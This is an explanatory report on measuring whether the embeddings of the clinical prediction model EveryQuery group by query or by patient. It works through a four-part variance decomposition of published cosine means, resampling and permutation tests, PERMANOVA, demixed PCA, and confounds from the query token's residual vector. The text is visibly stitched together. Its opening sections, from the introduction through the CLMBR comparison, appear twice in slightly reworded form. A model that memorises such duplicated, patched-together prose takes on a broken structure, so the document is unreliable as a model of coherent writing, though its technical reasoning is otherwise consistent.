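# Are a model's embeddings organised by query or by patient? How to measure it and what it shows

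## The question and the model that raised it

A model that predicts medical events usually turns a patient's health record into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and computes its answer from that list. *EveryQuery* (Chandak, Kondas and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that computes the embedding from both the record and a question about the patient, such as whether a certain diagnosis will appear within 30 days. Each patient therefore has one embedding per question. If we collect the embeddings of many patients under many questions, those that lie close together may share a patient or a question. Chandak and colleagues found that the embeddings grouped by question, and took this as evidence that their model uses the question.

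### Records, tokens and embeddings

An electronic health record, in the structured form these models take as input, is a list of events. Each event has a time, a code from a medical dictionary (for a diagnosis, a drug, a laboratory test or a transfer between wards) and sometimes a number, such as a test result. The list excludes doctors' free-text notes. It can still be long. The 6,739 Stanford patients in the public benchmark *EHRSHOT* (Wornow, Steinberg and colleagues, 2023) average about 6,200 events each.

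Before a model can process such a list, its designers have to turn it into tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary. A code can serve as a token directly. A common method for numbers is to divide a test's range into bins and give each bin its own token. EveryQuery's vocabulary for MIMIC-IV, a public hospital database, has about 11,500 entries. One of them represents a result between 100 and 101 milliequivalents per litre on a particular test.

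The transformer, the kind of neural network behind most of these models, gives each token a vector (a list of numbers) and revises those vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from other positions into each position's vector, with weights that depend on the tokens. The vector at a position after a given layer is called the hidden state. After a few layers, the hidden state at the position of a kidney test also contains information from the diagnoses and drugs around it. In a causal transformer, a position can draw only on earlier positions, while in a bidirectional one it can also draw on later ones. The embedding is usually the final layer's hidden state at one chosen position.

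Nobody can read the separate numbers of an embedding, so researchers compare whole embeddings instead, most often by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is the sum of their entry-by-entry products, divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. The vectors' lengths don't affect the result, so (1, 2) and (10, 20) have a cosine similarity of 1.

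### Where the question can enter

A model that answers a question, or query, *q* about a record *x* has to combine the two at some point. The older approach, the fixed-embedding design, combines them at the end. One network computes an embedding *e(x)* from the record alone, and each task has its own readout, a last stage that turns the embedding into the answer *r_q(e(x))*.

Steinberg, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models Are An Effective Representation Learning Technique*, built a model called CLMBR in this way. They trained a recurrent network, an older type that processes a sequence step by step, to predict which codes would appear on a patient's next day of contact with the hospital. They then used the trained network as a "fixed feature extractor" that produced a vector of 400 or 800 numbers for each patient. For each of five outcomes, including death in hospital and transfer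 to intensive care, they fitted a separate small model to the vectors. This was either a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the entries into a probability, or a set of decision trees. The trees did no better than the logistic regression, even with large samples.

They also trained a complete recurrent network from scratch for each outcome, so that every outcome could have its own way of representing patients. The shared vectors beat those networks on all five outcomes, by 0.006 to 0.075 in AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is chance). I would not read this as a clean test of the two designs, because CLMBR learned from the hospital's records in general, while the separate networks learned only from cases with labels for one outcome. Still, a representation trained for one task is not necessarily better than a shared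 one.

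## The question and the model that raised it

A model that predicts medical events usually turns a patient's health record into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and bases its prediction on that list. *EveryQuery* (Chandak, Kondas and colleagues, 2026) described a model that computes the embedding from both the record and a question about the patient, such as whether a certain diagnosis will appear within 30 days. Each patient therefore has one embedding per question. Embeddings that lie close together may share a patient or a question. Chandak and colleagues found that the embeddings grouped by question, and took this as evidence that their model uses the question.

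### Records, tokens and embeddings

An electronic health record, in the structured form that these models take as input, is a list of events. Each event has a time, a code from a medical dictionary (for a diagnosis, a drug, a laboratory test or a transfer between wards) and sometimes a number, such as a test result. The list excludes doctors' free-text notes, but it can still be long. *EHRSHOT* (Wornow, Steinberg and colleagues, 2023) released the records of 6,739 Stanford patients as a benchmark, with an average of about 6,200 events per patient.

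Before a model can process such a list, its designers have to turn it into tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary. A code can serve as a token directly. For numbers, a common method is to divide a test's range into bins and give each bin its own token. In EveryQuery's vocabulary for MIMIC-IV, a widely used hospital database, one token stands for a result between 100 and 101 milliequivalents per litre on one test. The vocabulary has about 11,500 entries.

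Most of these models are transformers, a kind of neural network that gives each token a vector (a list of numbers) and then revises those vectors through a stack of layers. In every layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from other positions into each position's vector, with weights that depend on the tokens. The vector at a position after a given layer is called the hidden state. After a few layers, the hidden state at the position of a kidney test also carries information from the diagnoses and drugs around it. In a causal transformer, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, while in a bidirectional one it can also draw on later positions. The embedding is usually the final layer's hidden state at one chosen position.

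Nobody can read much off the separate numbers of an embedding, so researchers compare whole embeddings instead, often by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is the sum of their entry-by-entry products, divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. The vectors' lengths don't affect the result, so (1, 2) and (10, 20) have a cosine similarity of 1.

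### Where the question can enter

A model has to combine the record *x* with the question, or query, *q*, and often does so only at the end. A network computes an embedding *e*(*x*) from the record alone, then a separate final stage for each task, called a readout, turns the embedding into an answer. We call this the fixed-embedding design.

Steinberg, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models Are An Effective Representation Learning Technique*, built a model called CLMBR in this way. They trained a recurrent network, an older type that works through a sequence step by step, to predict which codes would appear on a patient's next day of contact with the hospital. They then used the network, without further training, as a "fixed feature extractor" that produced a vector of 400 or 800 numbers per patient. For each of five outcomes, including death in hospital and transfer to intensive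 care, they fitted a separate small model to the vectors. This was either a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the entries into a probability, or a set of decision trees. The trees did no better than the logistic regression, even with large samples.

They also trained a complete recurrent network from scratch for each outcome, so that every outcome could have its own way of representing patients. The shared vectors had a higher AUROC than those networks on all five outcomes, by 0.006 to 0.075. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. The comparison is not a clean test of the two approaches, because CLMBR learned from the hospital's records in general, while each of the other networks learned only from cases labelled for one outcome. Still, a representation trained for one task is not necessarily better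 than a shared one.

Wornow and colleagues later replaced the recurrent network with a transformer with 141 million parameters and an embedding of 768 numbers. They froze it and fitted a logistic regression for each of 15 tasks. It did well when labelled examples were scarce, but on new diagnoses, decision trees using counts of codes did better once there were more than 64 positive examples. Wornow and colleagues suggest that when a few codes are enough to predict a diagnosis, a general-purpose summary of the patient may be hard to adapt to that one task. This is a guess, but it points to an obvious weakness of computing the summary before the question is known. *LLMs can construct powerful representations and streamline sample-efficient supervised learning* (2026) still uses the frozen transformer with a logistic regression as one of its baselines. The design is also economical, because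 a hospital pays for the large model once and spreads the cost over many outcomes.

Steinberg, Fries and colleagues (2023), in *MOTOR*, pushed the number of tasks much further. MOTOR learns 8,192 of them together, each about the time until some code next appears in the record. A causal transformer computes a vector for the patient at each event. A linear map turns this into a vector *M_p* for each stretch *p* of future time, and every task *k* has a learned vector *β_k* of its own. The prediction is the hazard *λ*, the rate at which the event strikes patients who have not yet had it:

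$$\log \lambda_{kp} = M_p\cdot\beta_k$$

In MOTOR, *M_p* contains all the information about the patient and *β_k* contains all the information about the task, and a single dot product combines them. For a task outside the 8,192, Steinberg and colleagues either train a new *β* and leave the rest of the network unchanged, which keeps the embedding fixed, or retrain the whole network, which changes it.

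A fixed embedding represents a patient with the same vector in every task. There is therefore no difference between tasks to measure, and the cosine similarity between one patient's embeddings is always 1.

The alternative is to feed in the query along with the record, so that the embedding is a function of both, *h*(*x*, *q*). Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues (2025) did this in part in *Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders*. They wrote each record as plain text, put an instruction before it (for one task, to look for what bears on whether the patient will stay in hospital for more than seven days), and ran the whole text through a general-purpose embedding model. The query could therefore affect the embedding, but they still trained a separate logistic regression for every task, as with CLMBR. Their AUROC, averaged over the groups of EHRSHOT tasks, was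 0.769, the same as the frozen transformer's. Good scores with this method are weak evidence of the instruction's effect, because each logistic regression learns its task from its own labelled examples and could do so even if the instruction had no effect.

EveryQuery has no such second source. A single readout *r* serves every query, and the answer is *r*(*h*(*x*, *q*)).

### How EveryQuery works

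Autoregressive models could already answer a new question without further training. They generate possible continuations of a patient's record, token by token, and count how many of these simulated futures contain the event. Chandak and colleagues object that this is slow and works badly for rare events. If an event happens to one patient in 500, the expected count in 20 simulated futures is 0.04. They also object that the model never receives the question, so the user has to extract the answer from the simulations afterwards.

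In the first version, of March 2026, a query consists of a code and a window of 30 days. It asks whether that code will turn up in the patient's record within 30 days of the moment of prediction. The code becomes one token, which goes in front of the record, and up to 256 tokens of the record follow. (That is a small part of many histories. The MIMIC-IV data come to roughly 3,000 events per patient.)

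A 22-layer bidirectional transformer processes this sequence. The position that holds the query token, called the query position, can receive information from the record, and the record's positions can receive information about the query. The model could therefore process a potassium result differently, from early layers onwards, for a query about heart rhythm than for one about discharge, and the fixed-embedding design does not allow for that difference.

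After the last layer, EveryQuery keeps only the hidden state at the query position. This is the embedding whose geometry this report examines. Two small neural networks take it as input. One predicts whether the code will occur, and the other predicts censoring, which means that the record stops before the window closes, perhaps because the patient moved away, so nobody can know whether the event happened. EveryQuery uses the same two networks for every code.

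For training, Chandak and colleagues paired patients with queries at random. Labelling the pairs takes no extra work, since the later part of the record already shows whether the code appeared. No clinician would think of many of these pairs, such as a patient in for a vaccination and a query about an infusion rate. But random pairing is useful because the record contains no information about which query will come with it. A model that ignored the query token would have to give each patient the same risk for every code in the vocabulary, and would predict badly.

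The second version, of May 2026, kept this general plan and added a token for the duration, so that the window could vary. The published results cover windows from 30 days to 1,826 days, or five years. This version also covered three datasets: MIMIC-IV, with about 201,000 patients for training; the records of a large academic medical centre, with 1.65 million; and the NWICU intensive-care database, with about 21,000. The transformer has some 149 million parameters and an embedding of 768 numbers. The settings that Chandak and colleagues list imply about 4 million training pairs spread over 10,000 codes, or around 400 pairs per code. A code that one patient in a hundred goes on to receive would have about four positive examples, so the model can hardly learn each query separately and has to use some of what it learns from one code to answer queries about others.

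The query language stayed narrow. Readmission to hospital within 30 days, a standard task in this field, does not fit into it, because MIMIC-IV has 70 different codes for admission. Chandak and colleagues had to query all 70 and combine the answers. (A redesign in September 2026 widened the language and moved the code in question out of the input and into the readout.)

### What the authors asked

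Because the query is part of the input, the model can build a different representation of the patient for each query, but training may not lead it to do so. Chandak and colleagues wanted to know whether the query changes the representation or only selects an answer from a fixed summary of the patient.

The query must have some effect on the embedding, because the readout networks are common to all queries and receive only the vector at the query position. If this vector were the same under every query, the answers would be the same too. But the effect could take different forms. For a patient with failing kidneys, a recent hip operation and a history of depression, the model might encode all three facts in the vector whatever the query and add a label for the query's code, which the readout would use to pick out the relevant fact. Or it might encode mainly the kidney disease when the query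 is about potassium, and mainly the operation when the query is about discharge to a rehabilitation unit. Both could give the same predictions, but only in the second case does the query change what the embedding holds about the patient.

Chandak and colleagues answered that the representations are specific to the prompt, and in May they again reported "clear prompt-specificity". As evidence, they showed that embeddings of different patients under one query (same-query pairs) have higher cosine similarity than embeddings of one patient under different queries (same-patient pairs). But a fixed patient summary with a query label attached could also produce this pattern if the label takes up enough of the vector.

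## Separating the query's and the patient's shares of similarity

To measure the grouping in the first version of EveryQuery, Chandak and colleagues collected embeddings for all of the roughly 15,000 patients in the evaluation set under each of its 39 queries. They plotted the embeddings with UMAP, which places points on a plane and tries to keep near neighbours close together. In the plot, the embeddings formed distinct clusters by query, and each cluster contained patients from across the dataset.

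Pairs of embeddings from the same query had a mean cosine similarity of 0.82 (median 0.88), and pairs from the same patient had a mean of 0.72 (median 0.75). Pairs that shared neither still had a mean of 0.56 (median 0.59).

Two embeddings that share neither query nor patient have a mean similarity of 0.56. Sharing a query adds 0.26 and sharing a patient adds 0.16. The patient's contribution is smaller than the query's but more than half its size, so the caption to these results goes too far when it describes the embeddings as "organized by query, not by patient". The same three means also contain some information about the interaction component, the part of an embedding that is specific to one combination of patient and query.

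### Four parts of an embedding

Cosine similarity ignores length, so we can divide every embedding by its length without changing any of the similarities. We write *z_pq* for the resulting vector for patient *p* under query *q*. These vectors all have length 1, so the cosine similarity of two of them is their dot product.

Suppose that every patient has an embedding under every query, which statisticians call a fully crossed design. Each embedding then splits into four vectors:

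$$z_{pq} = m + a_p + b_q + c_{pq}$$

The common mean *m* is the average of all the embeddings. The patient effect *a_p* is the average of patient *p*'s embeddings over all queries, minus *m*. The query effect *b_q* is the average of all patients' embeddings under query *q*, minus *m*. The interaction *c_pq* is what remains of patient *p*'s embedding under query *q* after subtracting *m*, *a_p* and *b_q*. If kidney disease moves a patient's embedding the same way under every query, the movement is part of *a_p*. If it moves the embedding only under the query about potassium, most of the movement is part of *c_pq*.

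Subtracting the embeddings of two patients under one query shows why the interaction matters:

$$z_{pq}-z_{p'q} = (a_p-a_{p'}) + (c_{pq}-c_{p'q})$$

The query effect cancels out because it shifts all patients by the same vector, so only the interaction can change where patients lie relative to one another.

Now take the dot product of two embeddings that share a query but not a patient. Multiplying out the four parts gives sixteen products. Averaged over all such pairs, *m*·*m* and *b_q*·*b_q* remain, and the others come to almost nothing, because the patient effects sum to zero over patients, the query effects sum to zero over queries, and the interactions sum to zero over either. Write *V* for the average squared length of each part and *s* for the mean cosine of each kind of pair. The same steps for the other pairs give:

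$$s_{\text{query}} = V_{\text{mean}}+V_{\text{query}}$$
$$s_{\text{patient}} = V_{\text{mean}}+V_{\text{patient}}$$
$$s_{\text{neither}} = V_{\text{mean}}$$

That makes three equations for four unknowns. The fourth equation comes from comparing an embedding with itself, where the cosine is always 1:

$$V_{\text{mean}}+V_{\text{patient}}+V_{\text{query}}+V_{\text{interaction}} = 1$$

Solving for the interaction gives

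$$V_{\text{interaction}} = 1 - s_{\text{query}} - s_{\text{patient}} + s_{\text{neither}}$$

So three mean cosines are enough to determine all four squared lengths. The main comparison is the difference between the same-query and same-patient means, which equals *V*_query − *V*_patient and does not include the interaction. If same-query pairs are more similar, that shows only that the query's average effect is larger than the patient's.

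(The "almost nothing" above hides a small correction. With only 39 queries, effects that sum to zero must point slightly away from each other on average. The formulas therefore estimate the four parts for the wider population of patients and queries. For these 39 queries themselves, about 0.007 moves from the query effect to the common mean, and the interaction changes by less than 0.001.)

### What the published means imply

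Chandak and colleagues did not calculate this split. The following figures are our own arithmetic on their three means:

| Part | Calculation | Squared length | Share of variance around the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common mean | 0.56 | 0.56 | – |
| Query effect | 0.82 − 0.56 | 0.26 | 59% |
| Patient effect | 0.72 − 0.56 | 0.16 | 36% |
| Interaction | 1 − 0.82 − 0.72 + 0.56 | 0.02 | 5% |

More than half of the squared length comes from the mean common to all embeddings, for reasons given in the next section. The last column excludes this mean and shows the other parts as fractions of their total, 0.44.

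The interaction is small, but its size is uncertain. Rounding alone could put each published mean off by up to 0.005, and the three errors can add up in the formula for the interaction. The true value could therefore be anywhere from about 0.005 to 0.035, or 1% to 8% of the variance. Rounding cannot change the order of the other two parts, since it cannot move either by more than 0.01.

It helps to set the published means beside some ideal cases. In the table, every model has the same common mean as EveryQuery.

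| Model | Same query | Same patient | Neither | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the patient | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Ignores the query | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Purely additive | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Interaction only | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| EveryQuery, first version | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.02 |

An additive model can divide the 0.44 between patient and query in any proportion. The one in the row above assigns 0.27 to the query and 0.17 to the patient, and is within 0.01 of EveryQuery on every mean. Such a model is the fixed patient summary with a query label attached. The three means can hardly rule out that EveryQuery works this way, but the close match does not show that it does, since even a small interaction might greatly affect the answers.

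If a model's embeddings depend only on the interaction between query and patient, the query changes each patient's representation as much as possible, but pairs that share a query are no more similar than unrelated pairs. Such a model would fail the test that EveryQuery passed, so clustering by query is a poor measure of how much the query changes a patient's representation.

The calculation assumes that Chandak and colleagues averaged over all pairs of each kind, or over a random sample of them, and that every patient has an embedding under every query. It also requires means, because medians don't add up across the four parts. If we put the medians into the formula, the interaction comes out at 1 − 0.88 − 0.75 + 0.59 = −0.04, which is impossible for a squared length.

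All three medians are higher than the corresponding means, and the gap is widest for same-query pairs. A minority of those pairs must have much lower similarity than the rest. Perhaps a few queries have loose clusters, or a few unusual patients lie far from everyone else under every query, since a mean of 0.82 is compatible with either.

Dividing by length can also create an interaction. For example, with two patients and two queries, the original embeddings might be (1, 1) and (1, 3) for one patient and (3, 1) and (3, 3) for the other. These are additive, because the patient determines the first entry and the query determines the second. After division by length they become roughly (0.71, 0.71), (0.32, 0.95), (0.95, 0.32) and (0.71, 0.71). Splitting these as before gives the interaction about 3% of the variance, up from zero. Division by length can also remove an interaction, if the interaction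 only stretches or shrinks an embedding. EveryQuery's readout receives the vectors with their original lengths, so an interaction of 5% measured on the normalised vectors could be partly an artefact, and the measurement could also miss something that the readout uses.

### Why billions of pairs are only 39 queries

The evaluation set contains more than four billion same-query pairs and about 11 million same-patient pairs. Treating each pair as a separate measurement would give a standard error close to zero, which would be wrong because the same-patient pairs all reuse the same 39 queries. A query with unusual embeddings affects 38 of the 741 possible query pairs for every patient.

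Chandak and colleagues report no intervals for their means, but a researcher can estimate them by resampling whole patients and whole queries. The researcher randomly draws, with replacement, 39 queries from the 39 and, separately, as many patients as there are in the data. The four parts are then recalculated from the embeddings for every combination of the drawn patients and queries. After perhaps a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives an approximate interval. When a query is drawn twice, its two copies have a cosine of exactly 1 for the same patient. Counting them as different queries would raise the same-patient mean by about 0.007, which is a third of the estimated interaction.

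A rough calculation suggests that the small number of queries could leave the gap of 0.10 between the query's part and the patient's uncertain. If the query effects all lie along one direction and are normally distributed, the standard error of their average squared length is √(2/38), or 23%, of its value. For a value of 0.26, that is 0.06, so two standard errors (0.12) exceed the gap. If the effects are instead spread evenly over ten directions, the standard error falls to about 0.02 and the gap looks reliable. With 15,000 patients, the standard error of the patient part is only about 1% of its value even in the one-direction case, so adding queries would reduce the uncertainty much more than adding patients.

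The choice of queries also limits the conclusion. The 39 codes were a random sample, some of which Chandak and colleagues had withheld from training. An interval from resampling would apply to other codes sampled in the same way, but not to the few outcomes that a hospital cares about, which might lie much closer together or further apart.

Permutation tests check only whether an effect exists. The researcher calculates a statistic, shuffles the labels many times, and counts how often the shuffled data give a value at least as large. *Permutation tests for multi-factorial analysis of variance* (Anderson and ter Braak, 2003) gives a rule for the difficult step, which is deciding what to shuffle. Labels should move only between units that would be interchangeable if the tested effect were absent, and they should stay within the levels of the other factors so that those factors' effects remain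 constant. To test for a query effect in EveryQuery, one would shuffle the 39 query labels separately within each patient.

A permutation test that compares groups of queries has to shuffle whole queries. For example, if we test whether queries about laboratory tests have different embeddings from queries about drugs, each query's 15,000 embeddings must stay together, because a query belongs to the same group for every patient. With three queries in each group, there are only 10 distinct ways to divide them, so the p-value cannot fall below 0.1 however many patients there are. Four queries in each group allow 35 divisions, which lowers the minimum to about 0.03.

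Anderson and ter Braak tested the effect of ignoring these larger units when shuffling. They simulated data with no difference between the groups and, in the worst case, very skewed errors. Tests that shuffled whole units wrongly found a difference about 5% of the time, as intended. Shuffling single observations raised the rate to about 7%, and one method that shuffled residuals (what is left after subtracting estimated effects) raised it to 10%.

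The interaction is harder to test. A shuffle that keeps both the patient effects and the query effects constant can only reproduce the observed arrangement, so Anderson and ter Braak found no exact test based on the usual ratio of variances. Their approximate method subtracts the patient and query averages and shuffles the residuals. It works when there are several observations for each combination of patient and query, and their simulations had five. EveryQuery's predictions are deterministic, so the same record and query always give the same embedding, and each combination has only one observation. PRIMER-e, which makes software for these analyses, explains that the interaction then cannot be separated from residual variation. Its program issues a warning and lets the user drop the interaction from the model.

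This is less of a problem for a deterministic model than for a field experiment, because embeddings contain no measurement error. The calculated interaction is really present in those vectors, but we don't know whether it follows a stable pattern. A researcher could test this by embedding several moments from each patient's history, or by retraining the model from a different random start, and checking whether the same combinations have similar interactions each time.

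EveryQuery's shared readout already guarantees that the query affects the embedding, and nobody doubts that patients differ, so a tiny p-value for either effect would add nothing. The sizes of the effects are more informative, given with intervals that don't understate the uncertainty.

### Permutational analysis of variance

Permutational multivariate analysis of variance (PERMANOVA) is an established method for splitting up variation in this way when each observation is a vector. It starts from a table of distances between observations, so it also works when there is no sensible way to average the observations. Ecologists use it to compare the species found at different sites.

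For vectors of length 1, cosine similarity converts directly into squared distance:

$$d^2 = 2 - 2\cos$$

EveryQuery's mean squared distances are therefore 0.36 for same-query pairs, 0.56 for same-patient pairs and 0.88 for pairs that share neither. The variance within a group is half its mean squared distance, so it is 0.18 among embeddings for the same query and 0.44 across unrelated pairs. The query accounts for the difference of 0.26, which is 59% of 0.44, as before.

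*Multidimensional scaling informed by F-statistic* (2026) gives a formula for the test statistic, called the pseudo-*F*, in terms of these distances. For *N* observations in *K* groups of equal size, it is

$$F = \left(\frac{\sum_{i,j} d_{ij}^2}{K\sum_{i,j}\varepsilon_{ij}\,d_{ij}^2}-1\right)\cdot\frac{N-K}{K-1}$$

where *ε_ij* is 1 if observations *i* and *j* belong to the same group and 0 otherwise. The fraction inside the brackets is the total variation divided by the variation within groups. If grouping the observations makes no difference, the fraction is close to 1 and *F* is small. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which *F* is at least as large as in the real data.

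With the queries as groups, EveryQuery's means imply a pseudo-*F* of about 22,000. That value depends more on the size of the evaluation set than on the model. With 150 patients instead of 15,000 and the same geometry, it would be a little over 200. The query's share of the variance would be 59% in both cases, so that share is the figure to compare between models.

A design with several factors needs the matrix form, which *Multi-modal and multi-region distance model for neuroimaging* (2026) sets out. Let *D*² be the table of squared distances between *n* observations, *I* the identity matrix and **1** a column of ones. The first step turns the distances into dot products measured from the common mean:

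$$G = \left(I-\tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}\right)\left(-\tfrac12 D^2\right)\left(I-\tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}\right)$$

The next step uses a projection matrix *H*, built from the labels, which replaces each observation by the value that its labels predict. If the only labels are queries, that value is the average for the query. With *p* columns in the table of labels, the statistic is

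$$F = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(HGH)/(p-1)}{\operatorname{tr}\big((I-H)\,G\,(I-H)\big)/(n-p)}$$

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The trace in the numerator measures the variation that the labels explain, and the trace in the denominator measures the variation they don't. Different choices of *H* isolate the variation explained by the patients, the queries or, if there are repeated observations, their interaction.

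When the distances are Euclidean, PERMANOVA divides up the ordinary variance, as *Extension of PERMANOVA to Testing the Mediation Effect of the Microbiome* (2022) points out. For cosine similarities in a fully crossed design, it therefore gives the same shares as subtracting means. Subtracting means is also more practical, because a full table for EveryQuery would hold some 340 billion distances.

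The method is more useful when some patients lack an embedding under some queries, or when a researcher wants to know how much of the patient effect comes from age or record length. The explanations then overlap, and the variance they share could be assigned to any of them. The mediation paper fits the explanations in a fixed order, so that each one receives only the variance the earlier ones leave unexplained, and it recommends fitting possible confounders first. If record length is fitted before the patient's identity, the patient's share contains only differences that record length can't explain.

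The standard formula for calculating the shares squares the distances it receives, so the correct input for cosine similarities is √(2 − 2cos). If a researcher supplies 1 − cos, which many programs call "cosine distance", the formula squares a quantity that is already proportional to a squared distance, and the shares no longer match the decomposition of the vectors.

The other problem is that PERMANOVA can give a significant result when groups have the same centre but different amounts of spread. *Quantifying the spatiotemporal mechanical dynamics of engineered cardiac microbundles* (2026) therefore paired it with PERMDISP, which tests for differences in spread by comparing how far observations lie from the centres of their groups. EveryQuery could well need such a test, since the gap between its mean and median for same-query pairs may come from a few loose clusters.

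### Demixed principal component analysis

A share of the variance doesn't show which directions the variance lies in. The interaction's 5% might lie in one or two directions, where a readout could easily pick it up, or be spread thinly over hundreds. The query and patient effects might occupy separate directions or the same ones.

After the four small vectors in the normalisation example are divided by their lengths, the patient and the query each account for about 49% of the variance. These shares alone don't show that the patient and query effects lie along the same line, or that two of the four embeddings are identical. Those two embeddings belong to different patients and different queries, but no readout could tell them apart.

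Demixed principal component analysis, or dPCA, looks for directions in the embedding space that vary mainly with the query and others that vary mainly with the patient. Kobak, Brendel and colleagues developed it for recordings of many neurons at once, in *Demixed principal component analysis of population activity in higher cortical areas* (2014). Neurons in the front of the brain often respond to several things together, such as a stimulus the animal felt and the decision it then made, just as a single entry of an embedding may vary with both patient and query.

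Ordinary principal component analysis compresses data into the few directions along which they vary most. It finds a decoder *D* and an encoder *E* that minimise the squared reconstruction error ‖*X* − *EDX*‖², where *X* is the data matrix with the mean subtracted. The decoder reduces each observation to a few numbers, and the encoder rebuilds the observation from them. This method doesn't use the query or patient labels, so a direction it finds can easily mix the two factors.

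dPCA first splits the data by their labels. For EveryQuery, *X* would have 768 rows, one for each entry of the embedding, and one column for each patient under each query. The split is the one we have already used:

$$X = X_{\text{patient}} + X_{\text{query}} + X_{\text{interaction}}$$

In a balanced design the three parts are uncorrelated and their covariances add up to the covariance of *X*, as *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* (2016), a later account of the method, proves. dPCA then finds a separate decoder and encoder for each part *φ*, by minimising

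$$L_\varphi = \|X_\varphi - E_\varphi D_\varphi X\|^2$$

The decoder has to work from the complete embeddings *X*, but the target is only one part of them. For the query part, it must find a few weighted sums of the 768 entries from which the encoder can rebuild the query effects and nothing else. The loss can also be written as two terms:

$$L_\varphi = \|X_\varphi - E_\varphi D_\varphi X_\varphi\|^2 + \|E_\varphi D_\varphi (X - X_\varphi)\|^2$$

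A good decoder keeps both terms small. The first is the part of the query effect that the reconstruction misses, and the second is the patient and interaction variance that leaks into the reconstruction.

The solution first uses linear regression to predict *X_φ* from *X*, then applies ordinary principal component analysis to the predictions to find their main directions. The 2016 account also penalises large weights to keep the decoder from fitting noise in the sample, and sets the strength of the penalty by cross-validation.

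Kobak and colleagues tried dPCA on 832 neurons from two monkeys. The monkeys felt two vibrations on a fingertip, three seconds apart, and pressed a button to report which had the higher frequency. The data covered six frequencies of the first vibration and both decisions. Most single neurons responded to several things at once, but dPCA found components that each varied almost purely with either the frequency or the decision. Together the components captured nearly as much variance as the same number of ordinary principal components.

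About 90% of the variance in those recordings depended only on time within a trial, not on the frequency or the decision. Kobak and colleagues note that researchers usually don't analyse or show such components, which makes it easy to overestimate how much of the activity concerns the task. EveryQuery's common mean is comparable and makes up 56% of the squared length.

*The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information and flexibly adjusts its sensory processes* (2025) compared neural activity in three tasks and used dPCA to measure how much of the variance came from the task, how much from the location of a target, and how much from their interaction. This comes closer to the problem of patients and queries, since the task corresponds to the query and the target's location to the patient.

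Other standard methods would be a poorer fit. Linear discriminant analysis finds the directions that best separate labelled groups but ignores how much of the data those directions represent, so it could separate 39 queries perfectly using a tiny part of the embedding. It also works with only one set of labels at a time. Classical multivariate analysis of variance accepts several sets, but it separates each factor from the residual noise, not from the other factors.

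dPCA has limits of its own. Every combination of patient and query must be present, and uneven numbers can produce correlations that aren't really there. The 2016 account gives an example with two factors that are unrelated to each other. With ten observations for each combination, the two measured variables have no correlation. With 100 observations for two of the combinations and ten for the others, the correlation rises to 0.8. The remedy is to average the observations for each combination first and give all combinations equal weight. EveryQuery's evaluation set is balanced already, but its training pairs, which match patients with queries at random, are not.

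The method also needs enough entries. The brain recordings needed about 100 neurons for a satisfactory separation, and EveryQuery's 768 entries are well above that, though neurons and embedding entries may not be comparable. The number of queries is again the tighter limit. The effects of 39 queries can span at most 38 directions, and a decoder fitted to those queries may not work for a new code. One can check this by fitting the decoder on some of the queries and patients and measuring how well it separates the effects of query and patient on the rest.

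## What can make embeddings look organised by query

EveryQuery's embeddings could group by query for reasons that have little to do with how the model uses the query. For instance, each embedding comes from the query token's position, and some queried events are far more common than others. A researcher can test these explanations without training a new model.

### The query token's own vector

Before the first layer, the hidden state at the query position is the query token's vector from the model's vocabulary table. Nothing from the patient's record has reached it yet, so all 15,000 patients have the same vector under a given query. The same-query mean is therefore 1, and the query accounts for 100% of the variance.

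Later layers don't replace this vector. In a transformer, residual connections add each layer's output to what was already there:

$$h_L = e_q + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Delta_\ell(x,q)$$

Here *e_q* is the query token's vector, *Δ_ℓ* is the update from layer *ℓ*, and *h_L* is the hidden state after *L* layers, before a final rescaling. Only the updates can contain information about the patient.

Suppose that the updates add up to a vector that depends only on the patient, and that the vectors for all the patients and query tokens are perpendicular to one another. If the patient's vector has *r* times the squared length of *e_q*, the cosine is 1/(1 + *r*) for same-query pairs and *r*/(1 + *r*) for same-patient pairs. If the patient's vector is half as long as *e_q*, *r* is 0.25 and the cosines are 0.8 and 0.2. The embeddings would then group strongly by query just because the patient's vector is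 shorter than *e_q*.

Running the same patients and queries through an untrained copy of the 22-layer transformer, with random weights, shows how much of the grouping comes from the design alone. The attention weights in an untrained network are nearly equal, so each attention layer adds roughly an average over the positions that the query position can attend to. EveryQuery's transformer uses the ModernBERT design, in which every third layer attends to the whole sequence, here about 257 positions. The other layers attend only to nearby positions, about 65 for a position at the front of the sequence. An average of 65 unrelated vectors is about an eighth as long as one of them, and an average of 257 is about a sixteenth as long. These averages also differ little between patients whose records share many codes.

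An untrained EveryQuery would therefore probably form 39 very tight clusters, though how tight depends on the scale of the random weights. If so, the grouping by query existed before training, and training reduced the query's share of the variance from nearly 100% to 59% by adding information about the patient to the embeddings. The researcher should repeat the test with several sets of random weights, because a single set could be unusual.

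A trained model's final layer might group embeddings by query for a different reason than an untrained model's. Training could lead the middle layers to mix in so much of the record that the original vector hardly matters, and the last layers could then build a new grouping by query. Calculating the query's share after each layer would distinguish these cases. A share that only declines from 100% suggests that the grouping is left over from the input, while one that falls and then rises suggests that the later layers produce it.

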